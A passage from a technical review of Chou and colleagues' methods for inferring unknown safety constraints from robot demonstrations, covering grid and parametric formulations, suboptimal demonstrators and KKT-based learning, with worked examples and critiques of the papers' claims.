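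In the 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle, Chou and colleagues could list every shorter path instead of sampling. These paths cut the number of possible unsafe sets from 256 to three after four demonstrations. Even after the first demonstration, they eliminated about 96 per cent of the sets that safety alone would leave.

### Constraints compared with penalties

The journal version, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019), compares this method with learning a penalty by inverse reinforcement learning. The example is a grid with three rows and eight columns, in which a wall fills the middle row except for its leftmost cell. The demonstrator starts in the fifth column of the bottom row and wants to reach the cell two rows above. Each move costs 1, and the trip around the left end of the wall takes ten moves.

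A penalty of 9 for the wall cell directly above the start, falling to 3 at the two ends of the wall, is enough to explain this trip. Crossing at the right end would save two moves but add a penalty of 3. But from the bottom right corner, crossing there takes five moves instead of 13. The eight moves saved outweigh the penalty of 3, so a planner that uses the learned penalties goes straight through the wall.

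Chou and colleagues write that their method would prove every cell of the wall unsafe and plan around it. If the cells are independent, the single demonstration proves only that the four wall cells in columns two to five are unsafe. One unsafe cell immediately to the right of the start would explain just as well why the demonstrator didn't go around that way. To prove the rest of the wall unsafe, the learner would need another demonstration or the assumption that the obstacle is a single rectangle.

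### Experiments

Chou and colleagues tested the grid method on five problems. The first uses a single integrator, a point that moves by the chosen amount, up to 0.5 units per step. The second uses a double integrator, where the controls change the point's velocity instead. The other three use a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that travels at constant speed and can only steer.

| System | Unknown constraint | Demonstrations | Trajectories sampled | Sampling time |
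|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single integrator | U-shaped obstacle | 11 | 300,000 | 11.5 minutes |
| Double integrator | Two polygonal obstacles | 5 | 150,000 | 4.5 minutes |
| Dubins car | One polygonal obstacle | 15 | 10,000 | 2 hours |
| Dubins car steered by people | One box | 10 | 10,000 | 1 hour |
| Dubins car on hills | Maximum slope | 1 | 10,000 | 30 minutes |

Sampling took far longer for the car because the learner has to use the non-convex version of hit-and-run. In each case, recovering the constraint from the samples took two to five minutes on a laptop.

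With all 11 demonstrations, the single-integrator learner recovered the U shape without error, but this result depends on the smoothness prior. The guaranteed-unsafe set was much smaller than the obstacle and left out the cells along the obstacle's long straight edges. The double integrator gave similar results, and the car's error was close to zero.

Small errors in these experiments are hard to interpret. Chou and colleagues call their measure the mean squared error, but the formula takes the square root of the total squared error and then divides it by the number of cells. The grid for the U-shape has 1,600 cells, so a map with 256 wrong cells would have an error of only 0.01.

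In the hill experiment, the unknown constraint applies to slope, a feature of the state, rather than to the state itself. The car slips where the slope is 0.05 or more, and the learner has a map of the slope at each position. It divides slopes from 0 to 0.15 into cells of width 0.005. One demonstration was enough to recover the limit exactly, partly because slope is a single number, so one drive can visit many of the safe cells, and partly because the true limit falls on a boundary between cells. A limit of 0.052 would fall inside a cell, and labeling whole cells safe or unsafe could not represent it.

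### Only the outer shell can be learned

Let $\Delta x$ be the farthest the system can move in one time step. Chou and colleagues prove that with independent cells, the learner can never show that a state deeper than $\Delta x$ inside the unsafe set is unsafe:

1. To prove a state unsafe, the learner needs a cheaper trajectory on which every other state is known to be safe.
2. The states just before and after the unsafe one are therefore safe.
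3. Each of them is at most $\Delta x$ away, so the boundary of the unsafe set is no farther than that.

If a robot moves half a metre per step around a pillar of radius 5 metres, it can learn at most the outermost half metre of the pillar, or 19 per cent of its area. For a system that moves continuously, the time step shrinks to zero, so it can learn only the boundary.

The learner wouldn't need to know about the interior if it knew the whole shell. A robot that starts outside the pillar and moves half a metre at a time must land in the shell before it can go deeper, so a planner that avoids the shell also avoids the interior. In practice, the learner usually finds only part of the shell.

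The cost function determines which part of an obstacle the learner can discover. When the cost is path length, the learner can discover corners, because cutting a corner is shorter than going around it. Along a straight edge, the shortest path between two nearby safe points runs beside the obstacle, so no shorter path enters it. A path that crosses a thick obstacle would be shorter, but it passes through several unknown states, and the learner can't tell which one is unsafe. This is why the single-integrator learner missed the long edges of the U. The two cells still in doubt in the 5 by 5 example are also in the shell.

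The dynamics can also prevent learning. If a car can reach its goal in the given time only by turning as sharply as possible throughout, there is no alternative trajectory to compare with the demonstration.

### Errors from grids and time steps

The guarantee for unsafe cells holds for a continuously moving system if each cell is entirely safe or entirely unsafe and the learner checks at least one point in every cell that a cheaper trajectory crosses.

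The second condition fails if the learner checks a trajectory at too few points. Suppose a lower-cost trajectory clips the corner of an obstacle between two checked points, and later passes through a safe cell that no demonstration visited. Because the trajectory must be unsafe somewhere and every other checked point is in a cell known to be safe, the learner wrongly marks the unvisited cell as guaranteed unsafe. This happened in the Dubins car experiment, where the guaranteed-unsafe set included some safe cells near the obstacle.

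Chou and colleagues bound these errors by extending the true unsafe set outwards by a fixed distance. If only the first condition fails, every cell marked unsafe lies within a distance $R$ of the true unsafe set, where $R$ is the radius of the smallest ball that can hold a cell. If both conditions fail, the distance is $R + D$, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two points on any one sampled stretch.

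For the Dubins car, $R$ is 0.35 and $D$ is 7.85, so the padding is 8.2 units. That is about as wide as the area where the car drove, so the theorem rules out almost no errors. Chou and colleagues found much smaller errors in practice, and these disappeared as they added demonstrations. When a new demonstration visits a cell that the learner had marked unsafe, they discard the sampled trajectory that led to the marking. They could also meet the second condition by checking more points on each trajectory.

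When cells are independent, wrongly marking one unsafe may make the planner miss a good route, but it can't make the planner enter an unsafe cell. A cell that is only partly safe is more dangerous. If a demonstration crosses the safe part, the learner marks the whole cell safe, and a planner may later drive through the unsafe part. Padding the unsafe set doesn't prevent this.

Smaller cells reduce the problem, but there are soon too many of them. Halving the cells' width multiplies their number by four in two dimensions and by 64 in six. Chou and colleagues consider this growth the method's largest shortcoming.

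### Demonstrators who are not optimal

People rarely find the safe trajectory with the lowest cost. Suppose we know that a demonstration's cost $c$ is at most $1 + \delta$ times that minimum. Then the minimum is at least $c/(1+\delta)$, and any trajectory with a cost below $c/(1+\delta)$ must be unsafe.

For example, if a driver takes 22 seconds to get around an obstacle and is at most 10 per cent slower than the best driver, the fastest safe time is at least 20 seconds. An alternative that takes 19 seconds is therefore unsafe, but one that takes 21 may be safe. As with the speed limit, a wider margin lowers the threshold and can leave the learner with nothing to infer.

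Suboptimality also makes short sub-trajectories less useful. The 10 per cent margin applies to the whole trip, and the driver may have lost all the extra time in a single turn. To prove that an alternative turn is unsafe, the learner must show that it would save more than 2 seconds, even if the original turn took only 4. Small changes that isolate a single state rarely save that much.

Chou and colleagues also offer a probabilistic version, which uses alternatives above the threshold. Each $O(z)$ can now be any number from 0 to 1, which represents the probability that the cell is unsafe. Cells on demonstrations still have probability 0. If a cheaper trajectory is unsafe with probability $p$, its cells must satisfy

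$$\sum_{z \text{ on the trajectory}} O(z) \ge p.$$

The left side is the expected number of unsafe cells on the trajectory. An unsafe trajectory has at least one such cell, so this expectation is at least $p$. If a trajectory with $p = 0.5$ crosses five unexplored cells, the learner could give each a probability of 0.1, or assign all 0.5 to one cell. The smoothness prior determines which solution the learner returns, so the probabilities depend on the prior as well as the data, and the guarantee no longer holds.

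They used this version when people steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. They assumed that any trajectory costing less than 90 per cent of the demonstration was certainly unsafe, and that the probability of being unsafe fell steadily to zero as the cost rose to the demonstration's. For a 20-second drive, an alternative under 18 seconds is certainly unsafe, and one of 19 seconds is unsafe with probability one half. The error was the highest of all their experiments. The 90 per cent threshold also relied on an assumption about how efficiently people drove. If someone drove so inefficiently that a safe shortcut cost less than 90 per cent of their demonstration, the learner could treat that shortcut as certainly unsafe.

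*DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same basic inference to teach a robot arm tasks that people describe in words, but it learns the cost instead of assuming it is known. It first learns the cost from demonstrations that the unsafe region doesn't affect, then learns the constraint from cheaper alternatives to other demonstrations. If the learned cost is wrong, a safe alternative may look cheaper than the demonstration, and the learner will label it unsafe.

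*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) treats a trajectory with a higher reward than the demonstration as only potentially unsafe. Its method trains a classifier on demonstrated states, which it labels safe, and on states from high-reward trajectories, which it leaves unlabelled. The classifier represents only one of the constraints that could explain the data.

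## Parametric constraints in many dimensions, 2019

The 2018 grid method needs too many cells when the constraint involves many quantities. The pose of a robot's hand, for example, has three position coordinates and three angles, so dividing each into 20 intervals gives 64 million cells. The method also certifies only the cells that demonstrations visited, and a finer grid makes both problems worse.

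In 2019, Chou and colleagues replaced the cells with a shape. The learner assumes, for example, that the unsafe set is a box, and looks for the positions of its faces. A box in six dimensions has 12 faces, so there are 12 unknown numbers instead of 64 million. The learner still gets its unsafe trajectories from hit-and-run sampling, but it can now draw conclusions about places that no demonstration or sample reached, though these conclusions depend on the assumed shape.

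### One unsafe interval

Suppose the constraint applies to a single quantity $k$, and the unsafe set is one interval from $a$ to $b$. Demonstrations visited 1 and 6, so both are safe. The values 3 and 4 are unsafe, because each was the only state not known to be safe on some lower-cost trajectory. The interval contains 3 and 4 but not 1 or 6, so $1 < a \le 3$ and $4 \le b < 6$.

| Values of $k$ | Status |
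|---|---|
| 1 and below, 6 and above | Guaranteed safe |
| From 3 to 4 | Guaranteed unsafe |
| Between 1 and 3, and between 4 and 6 | Ambiguous |

The learner can classify 3.5 and 0, although neither was observed. Any interval that contains 3 and 4 also contains 3.5, so 3.5 must be unsafe. An interval that contained 0 and 3 would also contain 1, which is safe, so 0 must be safe.

The conclusion about 0 depends on the unsafe points. If the learner knew only that 1 and 6 were safe, a small unsafe interval around 0 would fit the data.

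The learner can also use vaguer evidence. Suppose it knows only that at least one of 3 and 4 is unsafe. The unsafe interval must still lie between 1 and 6, so 0 is still guaranteed safe. But the interval might cover only a small region around 3, so 3.5 is ambiguous.

### The mixed-integer program

In general, a known function $g(k, \theta)$ describes the shape, and a state $k$ is unsafe when $g(k,\theta) \le 0$. The learner looks for parameters $\theta$ such that

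$$g(k,\theta) > 0 \text{ for every } k \text{ on a demonstration},$$
$$g(k,\theta) \le 0 \text{ for at least one } k \text{ on each cheaper trajectory}.$$

The version space contains every $\theta$ that meets both conditions.

"At least one" is a choice between alternatives, which a linear program can't express. Chou and colleagues encode it with binary variables and a large constant $M$. If a cheaper trajectory visits 3 and 4 and either could be the unsafe state, the learner adds a variable for each, $s_3$ and $s_4$, and requires

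$$a \le 3 + M(1-s_3), \qquad b \ge 3 - M(1-s_3),$$
$$a \le 4 + M(1-s_4), \qquad b \ge 4 - M(1-s_4),$$
$$s_3 + s_4 \ge 1.$$

When $s_3 = 1$, the terms with $M$ vanish from the first line and the interval must contain 3. When $s_3 = 0$, $M$ loosens the first line so much that that line has no effect. The last line requires the solver to switch on at least one of the two states.

Safe states also need binary variables, because a point can be outside an interval $[a, b]$ in two ways. For example, the value 1 is safe if $a > 1$ or if $b < 1$. A point can be outside an $n$-dimensional box in $2n$ ways, one for each face, so each safe state needs $2n$ binary variables.

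The constant $M$ has to be large enough. Suppose $M$ were 2, and a lower-cost trajectory visited 3 and 8. Switching off the conditions for the state at 8 would still require $b \ge 6$. If the true constraint were the interval from 2.5 to 3.5, the learner would rule it out and lose its guarantee. Chou and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if $M$ exceeds the largest amount by which any candidate could break a switched-off condition. The learner can calculate such a bound if it limits the range of $\theta$ in advance.

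The same encoding works for any shape built from flat faces, including tilted ones and unions of several pieces. For curved convex pieces, Chou and colleagues suggest a solver that combines logic with convex optimization. Zhang and colleagues still use a mixed-integer program when the form of the constraint is known but the system's dynamics are not. They first learn the dynamics from the demonstrations and then recover the constraint's parameters, using optimality conditions instead of sampled alternatives.

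### From single queries to whole regions

The learner classifies a state by testing whether assuming it is safe, or assuming it is unsafe, leads to a contradiction, as it did with the speed limit. Each test adds the assumption to the program as a condition and solves it again. No interval fits if 3.5 is assumed safe or if 0 is assumed unsafe, so the learner classifies 3.5 as unsafe and 0 as safe. It answers "unsure" for 2, because the interval could start at 1.5, which would make 2 unsafe, or at 2.5, which would make it safe.

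A planner needs regions, and a continuous space has too many points to query one by one. Chou and colleagues therefore ask the solver for the smallest distance $\varepsilon$ at which the guarantee fails. To find a guaranteed-unsafe region around a query point, they minimize $\varepsilon$ subject to two conditions:

1. The parameters $\theta$ fit all the data.
2. Some point within $\varepsilon$ of the query point, measured along each coordinate, is safe according to $\theta$.

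Every point closer to the query point than the minimum distance is unsafe under all the consistent constraints. The values nearest 3.5 that a consistent interval can leave out lie just below 3 and just above 4, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the learner certifies everything between 3 and 4 as unsafe. To find a guaranteed-safe region, the learner computes the nearest point that some consistent constraint forbids. From 0, that point lies just above 1, so everything between −1 and 1 is safe. In more dimensions these regions are cubes, and the learner repeats the calculation from other query points and joins the results.

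A faster method works when the constraint is a single box. The guaranteed-unsafe set is then an intersection of boxes, which is also a box, so the learner only needs to find its faces. It starts from a point known to be unsafe and finds each face by binary search, halving the remaining range with every query. Ten queries locate a face to within a thousandth of the initial range, so 120 queries are enough for the 12 faces of a six-dimensional box.

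The guaranteed-safe set is everything outside all the consistent boxes. It is harder to describe because the union of those boxes can have any number of corners. Chou and colleagues approximate it by searching outwards from the same starting point for where each direction becomes guaranteed safe, drawing a box through those points, and certifying everything outside the box. This method never certifies unsafe space, but it may miss some safe space. For example, if the obstacle could be either wide and low or narrow and tall, the box also covers corners that neither candidate reaches.

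For some constraints, such as limits on an arm's position and tilt, the safe set is the box. The guaranteed-safe set is then the smallest box that contains the demonstrations, as in the closure algorithm. Trajectories with lower objective values than the demonstrations are useful only for finding the guaranteed-unsafe set. They can't enlarge the guaranteed-safe set, because if any box fits the data, the smallest one does too.

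### When the number of pieces is wrong

The learner classified 3.5 and 0 on the assumption that the unsafe set is a single interval. If it is really two intervals, either conclusion can be false:

- If the unsafe set runs from 2.8 to 3.2 and from 3.8 to 4.2, then 3.5 is safe, but the learner has classified it as unsafe.
- If it runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 2.5 to 4.5, then 0 is unsafe, but the learner has certified it as safe.

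In both cases one interval still fits all four observations, so the learner cannot detect the mistake. A mistake like the one at 0 is more dangerous because it could let a planner enter an unsafe state.

Chou and colleagues prove three theorems about this problem. Let $N^*$ be the smallest number of simple sets, such as boxes, whose union is the true unsafe set.

| What the learner assumes | Result |
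|---|---|
| The correct parameterization | Both guaranteed sets lie inside the true sets |
| More than $N^*$ simple sets | Both guaranteed sets still lie inside the true sets |
| Fewer than $N^*$ simple sets | Neither guaranteed set has to lie inside the true set |

If the learner assumes too many sets, it can leave the extra ones empty, so the true constraint is still in its hypothesis class and the basic guarantee applies. To prove the result for too few sets, Chou and colleagues use an unsafe set made of two boxes. The learner knows from the data that one point in each box is unsafe. If it assumes a single box, that box has to include both points and the safe space between them.

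If $N^*$ is unknown, the learner can start with one box and add another whenever no constraint with the current number of boxes fits the data. This finds the smallest number of boxes that explains the observations, which may be less than $N^*$. The data can't set an upper limit, because there may always be another obstacle that no demonstrator had to avoid.

Chou and colleagues offer two ways to reduce the risk. One is to use a known upper bound on $N^*$. The learner keeps its guarantee however loose the bound is, but it will certify less. In the example, a learner that allows two intervals can classify only the four values it observed, because two tiny intervals could cover 3 and 4 separately, or one interval could cover both and the other could lie almost anywhere else.

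The other possibility is to collect more demonstrations. If someone visits 3.5 safely, no single interval fits and the learner adds a second. If someone takes a detour to avoid 0, a lower-cost trajectory through 0 has the same effect. As the demonstrations cover the space, the number of boxes approaches $N^*$ and the guarantee holds again. However, the learner can't determine from the data when it has reached $N^*$.

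Chou and colleagues also state that if the learner uses the fewest boxes that fit the data, every box must touch the true unsafe set. They reason that a box that didn't touch it would be unnecessary. The claim is correct when each unsafe trajectory has just one state in doubt, but it can fail when a trajectory has more than one. Suppose the only unsafe trajectory visits 3 and 8, and the true unsafe set runs from 2.5 to 3.5 and from 9.5 to 10.5. A single small interval around 8 fits the data without touching either part of the unsafe set.

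Rickenbach and colleagues propose building a selection of shapes, including half-spaces and ellipsoids, into their robot-arm system so that users don't need an expert to write one. This makes the method easier to use, but someone must still make sure the chosen shape can represent the real constraint.

### When no constraint fits

Demonstrations by people are rarely optimal, so some trajectories that the learner labels unsafe may be safe. If these labels conflict with the demonstrations, the program has no solution. Chou and colleagues therefore give each unsafe trajectory $j$ a slack variable $v_j$, which is 1 if the learner keeps the label and 0 if it drops it. They replace "at least one unsafe state" with "at least $v_j$ unsafe states" and minimize the number of dropped labels, while keeping the demonstrations fixed as safe.

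Suppose 1 and 6 are labeled safe, and 3, 4 and 7 are labeled unsafe. No interval can contain 3 and 7 without containing 6. Dropping the label at 7 restores a solution, whereas keeping it would mean dropping the labels at both 3 and 4, so the learner drops the label at 7.

That is the right choice if the label at 7 came from a careless demonstration. If a second unsafe interval really exists around 7, the learner should have added an interval instead. The data fit both explanations, so the choice depends on whether the user trusts the demonstrators or the assumed shape more.

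A false label that causes no conflict can do more harm with a parametric constraint than on a grid, where wrongly marking a cell unsafe only makes the planner avoid it. Suppose the true unsafe interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2, demonstrations visited 1 and 6, and the learner has wrongly labelled 3 as unsafe. A single interval around 3 fits the data, and any such interval must lie between 1 and 6, so the learner certifies 0 as safe even though it is unsafe.

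Checking a continuous trajectory at too few points can produce such a label, as it did on the grid. Chou and colleagues bound the resulting error in the guaranteed-unsafe set as before, but without the allowance for cell size. They also state that the guaranteed-safe set remains entirely safe. Their proof assumes that the true constraint fits all the labels, but the example above shows that it doesn't always. The claim does hold if the safe set is a single box, since the guaranteed-safe set is then the smallest box around the demonstrations, regardless of the labels.

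### Experiments in two dimensions

Chou and colleagues tested the method on six problems. The solving times in the table are for finding one consistent constraint, and each safety query requires solving the program again.

| Problem | Unknown constraint | Demonstrations | Sampling time | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in the plane | U-shape made of three boxes | 6 | 1.5 minutes | 40 seconds |
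| Point in the plane | Diagonal "I" | 4 | 40 seconds | 15 to 20 seconds |
| Seven-joint arm, computed demonstrations | Box in six dimensions | 7 | 12.5 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Seven-joint arm, human demonstrations | Box in six dimensions | 5 | 9 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Quadrotor, a drone with four rotors | Box in three angular velocities | 2 | 8.5 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Arm pushing a block | Box in the plane | 2 | 4 hours | 1 second |

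They measured coverage as intersection over union, the volume the estimated and true sets share divided by the volume they cover together. They measured accuracy as the fraction of each guaranteed set that the learner classified correctly.

In the U-shape test, the learner wasn't given the number of boxes it needed. After the second demonstration it was using two, and its accuracy fell because they covered some safe space. The third demonstration forced it to add another box, which removed the errors but reduced coverage, because a larger class of constraints supports fewer conclusions. After six demonstrations, the solver's single constraint matched the U exactly. The guaranteed-unsafe set may never cover the whole U, because the robot's step limit and the obstacle's shape leave parts that no lower-cost trajectory can expose.

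Chou and colleagues also repeated the 2018 U-shape experiment, this time specifying that the obstacle consisted of three boxes. The learner recovered the shape exactly from six of the original 11 demonstrations. The grid method had needed all 11 and a smoothness prior.

The diagonal "I" is a harder test because no finite number of upright boxes can reproduce a slanted edge, so no guarantee applies to the result. The learner needed three boxes after one demonstration, five after two, and six after three or four. Chou and colleagues also required each box to be at least 1.25 units wide and high, which lets the learner infer more but adds an assumption that could be false. Coverage of both the safe and unsafe sets was far better than with the grid.

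In another example, the obstacle was a single box, and the learner recovered it exactly from two demonstrations. For comparison, Chou and colleagues gave a second learner the obstacle's true shape, so it had to infer only the size of the penalty for entering. A penalty of 0.15 for each time step inside the obstacle was enough to reproduce both demonstrations. With other starts and goals, a planner using that penalty sometimes went through the obstacle, as the planner on the grid had gone through the wall.

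### Arms, drones and blocks

For the seven-joint arm, the unknown constraint limited the hand's position and orientation, as it might when a robot brings someone a full cup without coming too close. In practice, the constraint bounded the three position dimensions with a box and also bounded two tilt angles, while the sixth dimension, the remaining angle, could take any value.

The safe set filled less than one ten-thousandth of the space the learner searched. Coverage of the unsafe set would have been a misleading measure, because a learner that overestimated the safe region tenfold would still have scored above 99.9 per cent. Chou and colleagues instead compared the complements of the unsafe sets, which makes such errors visible.

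With seven computed optimal demonstrations, the guaranteed-safe set matched the true safe set, and the guaranteed-unsafe set matched the true unsafe set except for a small gap in one of the tilt angles.

For the human demonstrations, a person moved a virtual arm with hand-held controllers. Chou and colleagues treated alternatives as unsafe only if their cost was less than 90 per cent of the demonstration's, and used slack variables in case some labels were wrong. At first the learner wrongly ruled out part of the range of the unrestricted angle. Coverage stayed low until the fifth demonstration, in which that angle came near both ends of its range. The final sets were close to the true ones, but not as close as those learned from the computed demonstrations.

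The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and the learner had to find limits on three angular velocities while the drone avoided a known obstacle. The learner recovered both sets exactly from two demonstrations. The guaranteed-safe set is the smallest box around the demonstrated states, so an exact match means that the two flights together reached all six limits, which two ordinary flights would be unlikely to do.

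In the block-pushing test, the learner had no equations for how the block moves, so it ran the sampled controls through a simulator and kept the trajectories that did better on the objective. This made sampling take two hours per demonstration. The arm has too little control over the block to change just a short stretch of its path, so each unsafe trajectory contained many states that could have been the unsafe ones. A grid learner could have concluded very little from them. By assuming a single box, the learner produced guaranteed sets that matched the true ones well and contained no errors, even though the two hand-made demonstrations weren't exactly optimal.

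### The neural network and the choice of demonstrations

Chou and colleagues trained a neural network on the same safe and unsafe trajectories in every test, starting from ten random initializations. On the U-shape, it misclassified some of the corners. It kept up with the set-valued method only on the diagonal "I", where it didn't have to approximate a slanted edge with upright boxes. It did worst where unsafe examples were scarce or vague. They were scarce in the quadrotor test because the dynamics allowed few trajectories more efficient than the demonstrations. In the pushing test, the network couldn't properly represent that a trajectory is unsafe if even one of its states is. On the arm, it did better with the human demonstrations than with the optimal ones, because inefficient demonstrations can be improved on in more ways, which yields more unsafe examples.

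The two accuracy scores measure different things. The set-valued method's score is the share of states it certified as safe that are in fact safe, while the network's score is the share of safe states that it labelled safe. A network that labelled every state safe would score 100 per cent on that measure and zero on the corresponding one for unsafe states. The size of the gap between the two methods' scores therefore means little, but the comparison does show that the network made errors where the set-valued method made few or none.

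Chou and colleagues say they chose the demonstrations to be informative about the constraint. To see how much this mattered, they repeated the U-shape test with 35 random pairs of starts and goals. Accuracy hardly changed, but coverage grew more slowly. The random demonstrations covered more of the safe set and less of the unsafe set than the chosen ones, because many never came near the obstacle and so produced few unsafe alternatives. The small numbers of demonstrations in the other tests are therefore close to a best case.

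### How the program grows

A box in 20 dimensions has only 40 unknown numbers, but the mixed-integer program also needs binary variables for the data. The number of binary variables grows in proportion to the number of trajectories. When the unsafe set is a union of boxes, it also grows with the number of boxes, because a safe state must lie outside every box. In the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables, which Chou and colleagues name as the method's main shortcoming.

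In the experiments, they kept the programs small by discarding most of the samples. For the U-shape, they drew 100,000 unsafe trajectories for each short stretch of a demonstration and kept 50. Discarding samples can't make a conclusion false if the hypothesis class is fixed and contains the true constraint, because removing evidence only enlarges the version space.

Discarding samples is riskier when the learner chooses the number of boxes from the data. Suppose the true unsafe intervals run from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 2.5 to 4.5, and the learner discards its only unsafe trajectory through 0. One interval then fits the remaining samples, so the learner certifies 0 as safe. With the original samples, it would have had to add a second interval.

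## Constraints recovered from local optimality conditions, 2020

The 2018 and 2019 methods infer unsafe states from trajectories with a lower cost than the demonstration. The learner must know the cost function and have a demonstration close to the best of all permitted trajectories, which people rarely give. For example, someone guiding a robot arm around a table may smooth out the motion without considering a route around the other side. The learner must also find the lower-cost trajectories, which is hard for a system like a quadrotor, where changing one state affects many later ones.

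In 2020, Chou and colleagues replaced this search with a test of the demonstration. They assumed only that the demonstration was locally optimal, meaning that no small permitted change would lower its cost. A locally optimal trajectory satisfies the KKT conditions, so the learner looks for constraints under which the demonstration satisfies them, without having to generate alternative trajectories.

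### The conditions in one dimension

Suppose an operator wants to park a trolley as close as possible to a mark 5 metres along a rail, but must not pass an unknown limit $\theta$. The operator minimizes $(x-5)^2$ subject to $x \le \theta$. The KKT conditions give the constraint a multiplier $\lambda$, which measures how quickly the cost would fall if someone moved the limit outwards. There are four conditions:

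1. The solution obeys the constraint, so $x \le \theta$ (primal feasibility).
2. The constraint can push the solution only towards the safe side, so $\lambda \ge 0$.
3. A constraint that the solution doesn't touch exerts no push, so $\lambda(x-\theta) = 0$ (complementary slackness).
4. The pull of the cost and the push of the constraint cancel, so $2(x-5) + \lambda = 0$ (stationarity).

If the operator stops at 3, the fourth condition gives $\lambda = 4$. Since this isn't zero, the trolley must be touching the limit, so $\theta = 3$. If the operator stops at 5, $\lambda$ is zero and the demonstration establishes only that $\theta \ge 5$.

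In the workshop example, the non-negative multiples of the active constraints' normals were multipliers of this kind.

Now suppose the learner knows only that the mark is from 3 to 5. The operator who stopped at 3 may have been aiming for 3, in which case the multiplier is zero and any limit of 3 or more fits. The demonstration therefore no longer proves that any position is unsafe. If the learner instead knows that the mark is from 3.5 to 5, the multiplier is at least 1 and the limit must again be 3. Uncertainty about the cost affects the inferred limit here only if some possible cost would explain the stop without a constraint.

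The conditions can fail at a local optimum if the constraints are not well behaved there. For example, writing the limit as $(x-\theta)^3 \le 0$ allows exactly the same positions, but the slope of this function is zero at the limit, so no multiplier can balance the slope of the cost. The learner would then reject every limit for the stop at 3, including the true one. Standard regularity conditions exclude such cases.

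### From unknown costs to unknown constraints

Roboticists and optimization researchers first used the KKT conditions to recover costs. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd did this in *Imputing a convex objective function* (2011), and Englert, Vien and Toussaint applied the idea to robot manipulation in *Inverse KKT* (2017). Both papers assumed that the learner knew the constraints. When the constraints are known and the cost is a weighted sum of known terms, the problem is fairly easy, because the unknown weights and multipliers appear only in linear equations. For a trolley at a known limit of 3 with cost $w(x-5)^2$, the stationarity condition is $\lambda = 4w$.

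An unknown constraint introduces products of unknowns, such as $\lambda\theta$ in the third condition. *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control With Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger, 2019) avoids these products while recovering a cost and a convex constraint together. According to Chou and colleagues, its method tries each entry in a fixed, finite list of candidate constraint parameters. The result therefore depends on which candidates are listed. For example, a list of limits at 2, 4 and 6 metres would miss the trolley's limit at 3.

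### The 2020 program

Chou and colleagues search a continuous range of parameters instead. Let $g$ stand for the known inequality constraints, $h$ for the known equations (including the dynamics, start and goal), and $g_u$ for the unknown constraint. For demonstration $\xi_j$, stationarity is

$$\nabla c(\xi_j) + \lambda_j^\top \nabla g(\xi_j) + \mu_j^\top \nabla g_u(\xi_j,\theta) + \nu_j^\top \nabla h(\xi_j) = 0.$$

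Each demonstration has its own multipliers, but they all share the same $\theta$. The version space contains every $\theta$ for which the learner can find multipliers that satisfy the conditions for all the demonstrations. If the demonstrations are locally optimal, the true constraint is one of these, so the basic guarantee applies. Safety queries work as before.

The unsafe set is a union of pieces, each with flat faces:

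$$A(\theta) = \bigcup_m \bigcap_n \{p : a_{mn}\cdot p < b_{mn}(\theta)\}.$$

The learner knows the direction $a_{mn}$ of every face, and $\theta$ only shifts the faces. Enough pieces of this kind can approximate any shape, though the program becomes slow.

A state is safe if it lies outside at least one face of every piece. The program encodes the choice of face with binary variables and a large constant, as the 2019 method did. It also has a binary variable $q$ for each state and face, which the solver uses to select at least one face of each piece where complementary slackness holds. Only the selected faces can contribute to stationarity.

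That contribution is the product of $q$ and a term containing the multiplier, which we can call $L$. A product of two unknowns isn't linear, but $q$ can only be 0 or 1. If $L$ lies between 0 and 10, the program can replace $qL$ with a new variable $R$ and require

$$0 \le R \le 10q, \qquad L - 10(1-q) \le R \le L.$$

These conditions force $R = L$ when $q = 1$ and $R = 0$ when $q = 0$. The replacement is exact, so the whole problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program. As with the large constant, the bounds on $L$ must be loose enough not to exclude the true solution.

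Suppose the robot that travelled from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) with one stop was avoiding a box rather than a round pillar, and stopped at (0, 1). Its cost is $2x^2 + 2y^2 + 2$, which at that point falls fastest straight down. Only the top face can balance this, with a multiplier of 4, so the top of the box is at height 1. The demonstration restricts the other three faces very little. Even a box with no height, a horizontal line under the stop, would satisfy the conditions.

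The constraint can be nonlinear in the state, as long as the parameters enter linearly. In one test, the boundary of the safe set was a contour line of a fourth-degree polynomial in $x$ and $y$, and the learner had to find which contour. Chou and colleagues fully recovered the safe and unsafe sets from two demonstrations.

### Why a relaxed program keeps the guarantee

The exact replacement no longer works if $\theta$ can also tilt a face, because stationarity then contains the product of two continuous unknowns. Suppose the safe positions satisfy $\theta_1 x + \theta_2 y \le 2$, with unknown, nonnegative coefficients. The operator wants to get as close as possible to (2, 2) and stops at (1, 1). Stationarity requires $\lambda\theta_1 = 2$ and $\lambda\theta_2 = 2$, so the coefficients are equal. They add up to 2 because the boundary passes through (1, 1), so both must be 1.

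Chou and colleagues replace each product, such as $\lambda\theta_1$, with a free variable, which must be zero if the demonstration doesn't touch the boundary. In this example, the free variables equal 2 whatever the coefficients are. The relaxed conditions still imply that the boundary passes through (1, 1), but they no longer give information about its angle.

| | Exact conditions | Relaxed conditions |
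|---|---|---|
| Consistent constraints | $x + y \le 2$ only | Any coefficients that add up to 2 |
| Guaranteed safe | $x + y \le 2$ | $x \le 1$ and $y \le 1$ |
| Guaranteed unsafe | $x + y > 2$ | $x > 1$ and $y > 1$ |

The learner can no longer classify a point such as (3, 0), but it doesn't classify any point wrongly. In general, the relaxation can't cause wrong classifications. Any solution of the exact conditions also solves the relaxed ones, because each free variable can take the value of the product it replaced. The relaxed version space therefore contains the exact one, including the true constraint, so the guaranteed sets can shrink but not grow.

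The relaxed program can answer safety queries, but the $\theta$ it finds may be wrong. More demonstrations can make up for the lost information. If the operator also aims for (1, 3) and stops at (0, 2), the boundary must pass through both stops, which fixes its angle. Chou and colleagues tested the relaxation on an arm whose hand had to stay outside an elliptical region around some glassware. Two demonstrations were enough to classify the whole space correctly, and each query took 0.073 seconds on average.

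### Local and global optimality compared

Suppose two learners see the same globally optimal demonstrations. One uses the KKT conditions, and the other knows every lower-cost trajectory. The first can't learn more than the second:

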